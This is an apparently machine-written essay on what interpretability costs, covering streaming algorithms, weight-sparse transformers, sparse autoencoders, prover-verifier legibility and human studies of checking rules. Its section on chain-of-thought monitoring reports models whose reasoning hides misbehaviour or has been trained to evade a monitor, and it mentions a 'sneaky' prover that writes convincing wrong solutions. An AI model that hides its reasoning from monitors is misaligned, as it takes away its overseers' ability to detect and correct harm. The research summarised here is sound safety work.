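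| Fugu | The same planner as MPC, with a neural forecast trained on Puffer's data | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 |

Pensieve's developers had reported that it beat the buffer rule on emulated and real networks. On Puffer, it gave a worse picture than the buffer rule, and its slight advantage in stall time was within the margin of error. Pensieve's goal may explain part of this result, because it tried to maximise the data sent per second, while the other algorithms used a direct measure of picture quality.

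Fugu was the only algorithm that beat the buffer rule on both stalls and picture quality. The buffer rule stalled 46% more than Fugu, a difference of only about two seconds per hour of viewing. The buffer rule's picture quality also varied the most of any algorithm from chunk to chunk.

Fugu's success depended on both its neural network and its training data. When Yan and colleagues replaced the network with a linear forecast, Fugu stalled 2.5 times as much. At that rate, it would have stalled for about 0.33% of the main trial, more than the buffer rule, which makes no forecast. When they trained the network in an emulator, Fugu did far worse on real connections than every other algorithm. Retraining Pensieve on recordings of Puffer's connection speeds helped a little, but Pensieve still did worse than the buffer rule.

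Fugu's network only estimates how long each chunk will take to arrive, and an ordinary planning program makes the decision. Although the network is unreadable, an operator can check every estimate against the actual time a few seconds later.

### Learned schemes that later won

Two neural algorithms, Maguro and Unagi, have since beaten Fugu on Puffer. Like Pensieve, they learned by trial and error in simulation, but their simulations used recordings from Puffer. Maguro's developers reported 78% less stalling than Fugu. A network trained in simulation can therefore outperform Fugu if the simulation closely matches the conditions in which it will run.

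Their advantage disappeared elsewhere. *Into the Wild* (Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues, 2025) streamed 510 hours of video from servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai to 11,156 paid viewers in 93 countries. Maguro and Unagi each stalled more than three and a half times as much as Fugu. The buffer rule, which had come last on Puffer in March 2025, stalled about as little as Fugu but had lower picture quality.

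The sample was small, with only 20 hours from Mumbai, but the differences were large. Hoffman and colleagues also suspect that Puffer had become an easier test. The share of time that Fugu's streams stalled there fell by about half between 2019 and 2025 without retraining, perhaps because viewers with poor connections had stopped using the site. The buffer rule kept working in the new places because it had learned no patterns specific to Puffer's viewers. Lin and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals predicts the same reversal when too little of a learned pattern carries over to a new setting.

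### Turning a streaming network into a tree

A decision tree can copy Pensieve with very little loss. In *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019) built Metis, which turns a network into a decision tree using VIPER's weighting of important decisions. The tree for Pensieve had up to 1,000 leaves. After they pruned it to 200, it scored less than 0.6% below the full tree on a combined measure of picture quality, stability and stalling. Across Pensieve and a second network, which schedules data traffic, the trees lost less than 2%.

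A 200-leaf tree is still long, but its top levels were informative. The first tests concerned the quality of the previous chunk, which existing rules had not emphasised. Meng and colleagues therefore redesigned the network to feed this input directly into its final layer, and the new version, though still unreadable, scored 5.1% higher on average. The trees also needed less computing power to run. Loading Pensieve's network in a phone's browser added about 10 seconds to page load time.

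These losses are measured relative to Pensieve, which did no better than the buffer rule in the Puffer trial. A tree that copies Pensieve almost perfectly may still perform much worse than Fugu. The buffer rule is also much easier to read than a tree with 200 leaves, so a streaming service that wants a checkable policy may have little reason to use the tree.

### Noise, simulators and data

| | Chess | Aircraft | Video streaming |
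|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in outcomes | None in the rules of the game | Moderate, from pilots and sensors | High, from connections and viewers |
| Quality of simulator | Exact | Good for common encounters, weaker for unmodelled ones | Poor |
| Data | As many games as computers can play | Over 12 million hours of radar data, but few near-collisions | Years of video, but stalls in only 4% of streams |
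| Performance of the readable rule | About 250 Elo points below the network | Less safe, especially when a pilot does not comply | Level with a network trained on poor simulations, somewhat below one trained on real data |

Of the three cases, chess shows the largest clear loss. It has an exact simulator and no noise, both of which predict large losses in sequential control. However, three cases can't separate the effects of noise, simulators and data, and the quality of the readable rules also differs across them.

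Aircraft motion and internet speeds are both uncertain, but aircraft motion is much easier to model. Aircraft obey known physics, and their pilots choose from a few manoeuvres. An internet connection can slow down because of traffic that neither the viewer nor the server can observe. Replaying a recording of its speed also doesn't show how the connection would have responded to different video chunks.

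The evidence for ACAS Xa comes from simulations, and in that respect it is weaker than the evidence from Puffer. EUROCONTROL's model is also derived from one by Lincoln Laboratory, the American lab that pioneered ACAS X, so the test may share some of the design's assumptions. A randomised trial would take far too long because near-collisions are rare. EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring the system in service.

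More data could help learned streaming policies overcome the noise. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of video to reliably distinguish two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%. Puffer, with about 60 viewers at a time, needs 12 days to collect that much, while YouTube, with more than 60 million, needs about a second. A large company can therefore measure improvements that a university can't, but a test of a network similar to Pensieve on 30 million Facebook streams found no clear change in stalling.

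## What readable internals and readable reasoning cost large language models

Chess engines, collision avoidance systems and streaming algorithms each do one job, and engineers can score how well they do it. Most safety proposals are about general-purpose systems, and the closest existing examples are large language models, which answer questions, write code and operate other software. Nobody has written a readable program with comparable abilities, so researchers can't measure the restriction loss by comparing the two. Instead, they have tried to make one part of a language model readable, such as its weights or the reasoning it writes before answering, and measured how much capability the model loses.

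The near-zero capability losses on some small control tasks probably don't carry over to language models, because the inputs in those tasks were a few meaningful numbers, while a language model receives raw text. The next word is often uncertain, but training sets are large enough to reveal fine patterns anyway. Even the small experimental models in the next example were trained on about 35 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

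### Weights that a person can trace

Current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass numbers through a series of layers, with weights that set how strongly one number affects another. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, and a single neuron can take part in many unrelated tasks. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers whose neurons had only a few connections each (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

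The models learned to continue Python code. Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple choices, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. A circuit is the smallest set of neurons and connections that can still make the choice when everything else is frozen at its average value. Each circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

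The quotation mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. A person can follow every step, although the circuit's parts also have 32 connections to the rest of the network.

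A circuit for closing brackets in Python lists is harder to isolate because its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network. But the team understood it well enough to predict a mistake. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this mistake, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability.

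On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than the circuits for the same tasks in a dense model that predicted text equally well. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. A sparse model would therefore be about as capable as a dense model built with 0.1% to 1% of its compute.

Gao and colleagues could trade capability for readability in their sparse models. Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed shrank the circuits but made the model worse at predicting text. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both readability and prediction, because there were more places to put the same number of connections. However, they had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny number compared with current language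 models.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, examined single weights instead of circuits. It reports that many of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models. One of the models it tested came from Gao and colleagues. The result strengthens the case that sparse weights are readable, but it isn't evidence that making weights sparse now sacrifices less capability.

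### Replacing activations with a readable copy

In an earlier OpenAI project, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model's activations readable without changing its weights. Activations are the numbers that pass between layers while the model processes a text. The researchers trained a second network to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. They hoped each feature would have a simple meaning, such as "this text is in French". The largest dictionary had 16 million features and described one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model.

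The team then replaced that layer's activations with the rewritten version and let GPT-4 continue as usual. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute used for GPT-4's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

Researchers had often compared the damage from a rewritten layer with the damage from setting the whole layer to zero, which is so large that even a poor copy scores well. By that measure, the same rewritten layer recovered 98.2% of the performance. If setting the layer to zero raised the model's loss by 10 units, a copy that recovered 98.2% would still raise it by 0.18, and in a large language model a difference that small can correspond to a great deal of training.

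The 10% figure describes a 2024 method applied to one layer, so it is a poor estimate of how much capability a fully readable model would lose today. Gao and colleagues (2024) also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy, so the problem doesn't go away as models grow.

A developer can avoid this loss by running the model on its original activations and using the features only to inspect it, but the readable description still leaves out some of what determines the model's behaviour. The 2025 team tried a similar approach, training a sparse transformer alongside a dense one with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. The effect was weaker in a second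 test, on colons at the end of lines of code.

### Solutions written to be checked

Even if nobody can read a model's internals, people may be able to check what it writes, as they can check a short control program. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how much capability models from the GPT-4 family lose on school mathematics problems when they are made to write solutions that people can check.

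The researchers first trained a model solely to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They were slower and less accurate with these solutions than with ones the model had written before the training.

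To keep solutions checkable, the team set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier:

1. Train the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. Train the prover to play two roles. The helpful role earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role earns rewards for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, train a new verifier and repeat.

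After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as they could judge solutions from before training, and the model had become more accurate. But OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility*, reports that accuracy rose only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final accuracies at 60% for the legible model and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

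The outcome also depended on the verifier's size. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute worked well. One with a ten-thousandth made training unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover led to high accuracy, but the solutions were also hard to read. Poor training settings may explain some of this, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all. If so, checkable solutions could become harder to produce as the gap between models and their checkers grows.

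They also gave a reason to think that their measurement overstated the loss. The model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to convince the reader, whereas a person solving a hard problem usually does rough work first and writes a clean solution afterwards.

Kim and Lee tested that division of labour with much smaller models. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's work in a form a verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer. A convincing solution raised the translator's reward if the answer was right and lowered it if the answer was wrong.

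| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of test problems, so the loss almost disappeared. If its solutions really are easy to check, nearly all of the single model's 35-point loss was a search gap, meaning that checkable solutions existed but training one model to do both jobs didn't produce them.

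That condition is important because Kim and Lee didn't test the solutions on people. They report only that the translator's text generally became shorter and better structured. The 22.3% may also make the tax look too large, since the single model had no space for rough work before writing its solution. Kim and Lee think this could be another main cause of its low score.

Translation avoids a loss of accuracy but requires extra computation, because every answer needs a second piece of writing. A clean proof shows that an answer is right, even if the solver reached it in some other way. That is enough for a mathematics problem, but less useful to someone who wants to know why a model deleted a file.

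### Keeping the reasoning informative

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can have another model read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this may be far more effective than watching only actions and final outputs. Monitorability is how well a monitor can work out relevant facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to do harm.

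In *Monitoring Monitorability* (late 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to measure how well models can be monitored and warned that monitorability might not survive changes in training or further increases in scale. Models were easier to monitor when they wrote longer and more detailed reasoning, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Publishes Framework Showing Chain‑of‑Thought Monitoring Bests Output‑Only Oversight*, so a developer could improve oversight by using more computation. For example, if a smaller model solves the same problems as a large one at a third of the cost per word but writes six times as many words, using it would double the bill without reducing accuracy and give a monitor much more to read.

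Checking a model by reading its reasoning works only if the model does its important reasoning in the text. A model that can't solve a problem without written work has to write down at least some of the solution, but the text may leave out the steps that mattered if the model can solve the problem internally.

A year later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what gives models this ability. One cause is lower perplexity, which means less uncertainty about the next token. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining could solve more problems without writing anything down, and some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could also make it easier for a model to control what its reasoning shows. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies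 for monitorability, but they expect the reasoning of more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In documentation quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI reports that its Astra model's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

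One architectural change is looping, in which a model passes its activations through the same layers several times before writing each token, giving it more computation per token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares two such models at different numbers of loops on eight tasks. On most tasks, the length of the written reasoning stayed about the same as the number of loops increased. Changes in monitorability between four and eight loops also did not correlate significantly with changes in length. A developer who adds loops therefore can't tell from the length of the reasoning whether it is still informative.

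The trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its eventual output. The reward doesn't come from a monitor, so the training doesn't teach the model to fool one. The stage improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor. In models with undamaged reasoning, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

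*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) goes further and argues that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can improve monitorability as a side effect. If this happened reliably, readable reasoning would require nothing beyond the training developers already do. OpenAI's results on later models suggest that developers shouldn't rely on this effect.

Training the reasoning directly also has risks. Kirchner and colleagues preferred a separate translator partly because they feared that any pressure on the chain of thought could reduce a model's performance or teach it to hide its intentions. Bakker and Anwar's reward is designed to avoid teaching the model to hide its intentions. Measuring the reward's effect on accuracy across hard tasks would show whether the extra stage reduces capability or only uses more compute.

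### What more compute can and can't buy

In principle, a model with sparse weights can match a dense model's ability if developers spend 100 to 1,000 times as much to train and run it. If the dense model costs $1 million to train and one cent per answer, the sparse one would cost $100 million to $1 billion to train and $1 to $10 per answer. If the dense model costs $100 million to train, the sparse one would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Gao and colleagues measured this ratio on small models, so it could be higher or lower at that scale.

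Better training methods should reduce the ratio. For example, many neurons in the sparse models stop responding during training, which wastes computation. But part of it comes from the hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large blocks of neighbouring numbers at once. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, compared with about 60 trillion otherwise. When nonzero weights are scattered among zeros, the chip either wastes time on the zeros or has to fetch each weight separately. A chip built for sparse models would need extra space for wiring to connect every memory location to every arithmetic unit, so it could never fit as much computation as a chip built for dense ones.

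Gao and colleagues (2025) therefore consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way. They hope instead to make readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and to look for the same circuits in larger dense models. They also suggest building a sparse model that copies a dense model's behaviour only in an important area, such as deception. Either plan would leave the capable model unreadable, but would avoid the need to build a readable model at the frontier.

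If some abilities have no short description, no budget would make them readable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Even if every weight in a sparse model had one clear meaning, the circuit for such a task could be too large for anyone to follow. This would be a representation gap, like the one that arises when a short decision tree can't represent a policy with thousands of separate regions.

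Written justifications have a similar limit. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't explain well enough in words for someone else to check. Their method also needs training problems with known answers, so it doesn't apply directly to questions that nobody knows how to mark.

A developer can use more compute to get a longer chain of thought, but can't guarantee that it will include the decisive step. The most direct way to make a model depend on written reasoning is to limit what it can do without writing. But *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence from several models that this ability is closely linked to perplexity, which developers lower to make models more capable. Limiting it could therefore mean giving up better pretraining or avoiding architectures such as looped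 transformers. The resulting model would be less capable, and the sacrifice would grow with the developer's computing budget, because a larger budget could otherwise have been used to train a better model.

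## Whether people can check the restricted form

A developer who gives up capability to get a readable policy gains little if people can't find the policy's faults. Researchers rarely test whether people can find them. The 2025 evaluation by Kohler and colleagues, for example, measured computing time and program length instead, because studies with people are expensive. In the studies that did involve people, they were much better at following a rule than at noticing what was wrong with it.

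### When a tree is harder to read than a network

Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that no form of model is readable in itself. On a strict definition, a model is readable only if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and the model's numbers in a reasonable time. Human attention is limited, so a deep decision tree, a long rule list or a linear rule with many inputs may be less readable than a compact neural network.

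A tree with 1,024 leaves is quick to use for one decision but takes a long time to read in full. A network with eight inputs, four hidden units and four outputs needs 48 multiplications per decision but contains only 56 numbers, though being short doesn't make it easy to understand. Lipton also considers a looser definition, which requires each part of a model to have an intuitive meaning. A test in a tree, such as "is blood pressure below 90?", has one, but a hidden unit in a network usually doesn't.

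Trees lose this advantage if their inputs mean nothing to the reader. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) used a neural network to turn each screen of the video game Ms. Pac-Man into 16 unnamed numbers, and trained trees on those. In one decision, number 13 is above 0.81, number 7 is at most 1.97 and number 11 is at most 20.08, so the tree takes action 7. Fifty participants had to work out the tree's actions this way, which someone could do perfectly without any idea whether the actions were good. The published diagrams also stop at three levels, although Qian and colleagues measured the performance of the full trees.

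People can misread a rule even when its inputs are named. Lipton points out that in a linear rule for flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the rule also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who sees a positive weight might conclude that the rule is broken, when the weight may be positive only because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated.

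### Predicting apartment prices with a readable model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants could see its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only its predictions. All groups saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

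In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could see the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions best. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with hidden weights. On average, participants would have estimated prices more accurately by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

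The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and did not account for the single bedroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Correction of the mistake by people who saw the weights |
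|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Smaller than by people who did not |
| 2 | 750 | Prices ten times lower, closer to the US median | Smaller |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before seeing the model | About the same |
| 4 | 800 | Some participants read a warning that the apartment was unusual | Smaller without the warning, about the same with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the weights gave them too much to look at. People who could predict the model's output well may also have fixed on that output before making their own estimate. A single warning removed the effect, so better screen design might solve much of the problem. The participants were also members of the public with no special knowledge of property, and they were judging individual apartments rather than inspecting the model.

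### Looking for faults in rules

Inspecting a set of rules directly is also difficult. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023, *STL*) asked 62 people to check rules for robots playing capture the flag on a small grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements over time, such as "reach the flag within 20 steps and never enter a red robot's square". Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could obey them.

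Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The researchers presented the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The 13 people who knew formal logic well tended to score somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

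Participants were especially likely to approve rules that allowed the robots to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. If a set of rules allows 100 plans and 99 of them win, people could easily find a winning plan and miss the one that loses.

In a follow-up, also titled *STL*, Hurley and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method. Average accuracy was 65%, and neither active learning nor feedback made a significant difference.

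A more systematic search may help people find more flaws. Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* describes a study in which participants used new tools to look for flaws in an AI system's decisions. They found some, and markedly more once the researchers told them to use the tools in a structured way.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic readable or explainable. None had tested that claim on anyone other than its own authors.

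### Faults that readers found

Readable models have exposed serious mistakes. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described one that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. As Lipton explains, the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that was keeping them alive.

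Suppose 5% of the asthma patients die with the extra treatment, 15% would die without it, and 10% of other patients die. The model then ranks the patients who most need care as the safest. Testing it on held-out records would not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in those records received the extra treatment too. A neural network trained on the same data could easily learn the same pattern, but no single weight would make it obvious to a doctor.

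Similarly, in the apartment study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. Seeing the weights helped the researchers find a fault in the model but made participants less likely to correct it. The researchers knew the model well and were looking for its weak points, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

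In control, people have also repaired faults by hand. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) turned networks that play Atari games into short programs whose inputs are the positions of named objects (*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*). In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that a policy can play well by watching the paddle. One of the six tests in the Pong program used that paddle's height, which the researchers replaced with the ball's height. The edited program played the original game as well as before, and its performance no longer dropped in a version where the opponent stands still after hitting the ball. Delfosse and colleagues had earlier dealt with the same fault by hiding the opponent and training a new network.

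In Seaquest, the manual tells players to rescue divers, but the policies earned their reward by killing enemies and left the divers underwater. Kohler and colleagues added to the program one line that sends the submarine up. The program then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% before.

Both faults were already known from Delfosse and colleagues' work, so these examples are better evidence that readable policies are easy to repair than that their faults are easy to find. Marton and colleagues did find a new fault by reading their tree for a grid world, which never checked where the goal was. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) warn that updates based on human feedback can leave a policy no better or even worse, and that users may struggle to tell. Anyone who edits a policy should therefore test it again.

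### Questions a computer can answer about a rule

Some forms also make it easier for a computer to answer a person's questions about the model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared how the time needed to answer a question grows with model size for trees, linear rules and neural networks whose inputs are all yes-or-no facts. In the table, "fast" means that the time grows manageably, and "hard" means that it grows unmanageably in the worst case with every known method.

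| Question | Tree | Linear rule | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the facts that would reverse this decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these particular facts settle the decision, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | Hard | Fast | Even harder |
| If some facts are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to a yes? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

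The point score for keeping a hospital patient overnight illustrates these questions. It gives 1 point for being over 75, 1 for a fever and 2 for low blood pressure, and a patient with 2 or more points stays. A patient over 75 with low blood pressure and no fever has 3 points. Changing only the blood pressure would reverse the decision, and low blood pressure alone is enough for a stay. Among patients without low blood pressure, only those who are over 75 and have a fever stay, which is one of the four combinations of age and fever.

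A computer can find the smallest change that reverses a linear rule's decision by sorting the facts by how much each one supports the decision, then reversing the strongest first. Counting combinations is hard only when the weights are very large or precise numbers. It is fast with small whole-number weights, so a point score is the only form here for which all four questions are easy.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends this work to questions about a whole model. It shows that for trees and networks, finding a smallest sufficient set of inputs is easier for the whole model than for one decision, while for linear rules the reverse is true. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that a computer can efficiently explain an ensemble of only a few trees, but that having only a few models doesn't make an ensemble of linear models easier to explain.

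Barceló and colleagues do not claim to measure human understanding. Nobody could read a tree with a million leaves, but a computer can quickly answer most of these questions about it. The results also concern the worst case, so a particular small network may be easy to analyse.

Explaining one decision is also different from revealing the whole rule. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents a method that lets a lender give true reasons for its refusals while keeping its model secret. Suppose the lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. It might tell a young applicant that it refuses people who earn less than $5,000 and are 20 or younger. This explanation is true, and it lets the applicant dispute the facts, but it doesn't reveal that the lender also refuses older people with the same income. A regulator who wanted to check the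 lender's whole policy would need to see the rule itself.

### Behaviour over a thousand steps

A person can check every case for some rules that govern one-off decisions. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a task in which programmers set the access rules for a website that handles research papers. There are four kinds of user and five kinds of information, so 20 answers cover the whole policy, apart from conditions about timing. The cases for a control policy can't be listed this way, because each action changes the situations that follow.

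Understanding single decisions can give false confidence in a policy. Qian and colleagues fitted a linear formula to a network's actions in Lunar Lander, numbering the actions from 0 to 3 and rounding the formula's result to choose one. In their worked example, the result is 2.02, which rounds to action 2, firing the main engine. The decision looks sensible because the craft's downward speed raises the result. But over whole flights the policy crashed, and its return was −258% of the network's.

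The flaw comes from numbering the left engine as action 1, the main engine as action 2 and the right engine as action 3. If similar situations call for the left engine half the time and the right engine the other half, the formula averages the two numbers and fires the main engine. A reader could work this out from the form of the rule, but not by checking the example.

Agreement with an expert again predicted return poorly. For another Lunar Lander network, a tree chose the same action in 78% of states but earned 46% of the network's return. A set of linear formulas, one for each action, agreed with the network in 73% of states and earned 198% of its return.

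A small change in one number can make a policy fail. In the earlier feedback example, where a deviation grows by 10% per step unless a controller acts, a correction of 0.11 per unit of deviation reduces a deviation of 1 to about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps. A correction of 0.09 also pushes in the right direction every time, but lets the deviation grow to about 21,000.

Rules that are each sensible on their own can also combine badly. For example, a delivery robot might move forward one metre at a time, but step back one metre if a person is less than two metres away. If someone stands still in a doorway 2.5 metres ahead, the robot will move forward and back forever and never deliver its parcel.

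A simulation would quickly reveal both problems. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example runs alongside the rules, although these cover only the conditions someone thought to simulate.

### What a proof leaves for people to check

A proof can cover every step of every run, but only for the written requirement and the assumed environment. Suppose engineers prove that a lander never touches the ground at more than one metre per second. A policy that hovers forever meets this requirement because it never touches the ground. If the model of the craft leaves out fuel, the proof is correct, but the real craft still crashes when its tank is empty. The proof for ACAS X similarly assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

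Engineers could add a requirement to land within two minutes and include fuel in the model, but first they have to notice that both are missing. Proofs therefore shift much of the human work from reading the policy to reading the requirements. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal depends on people doing this well. Siu and colleagues' participants approved many faulty requirements, even though the requirements had only 17 to 49 symbols and were for robots on a small grid with opponents that never moved.

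That experiment tested people working alone on an unfamiliar task, without software to help them. An engineering team could have a computer generate varied plans that meet the requirements and then judge whether each plan is acceptable. Rejecting a plan in which the craft hovers until its fuel runs out is much easier than noticing that a formula allows it.

### How much checking each form supports

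Restricting a policy to a decision tree or code does little to ensure that people can check it unless the restriction also limits size and requires meaningful inputs. A tree with 1,000 leaves may still be less capable than an unrestricted policy, but a person can follow only its individual decisions and needs a computer to check the rest. The table assumes that the inputs have clear meanings.

| Form | Following one decision | Judging the whole rule by reading | Analysis by computer |
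|---|---|---|---|
| Point score with about five items | Seconds | Realistic for someone who knows the subject | Fast for all four of Barceló and colleagues' questions |
| Linear rule with 100 weights | Minutes with a calculator | Can reveal surprising weights, but their signs depend on the other inputs | Fast for three questions, and for an approximate count |
| Tree with eight leaves | Seconds | Realistic for someone who knows the subject | Fast for all four at this size |
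| Tree with 1,000 leaves | About ten tests if balanced | Unrealistic | Fast for three questions |
| Program of 20 to 60 lines | Minutes | Often realistic, but readers may miss conditions that have no effect | Depends on the program, and no method works for every program with unlimited loops |
| Large neural network | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Hard for all four questions in the worst case |

For control policies, every form in the table also needs test runs, or a proof based on a model of the world, to establish what happens over many steps.
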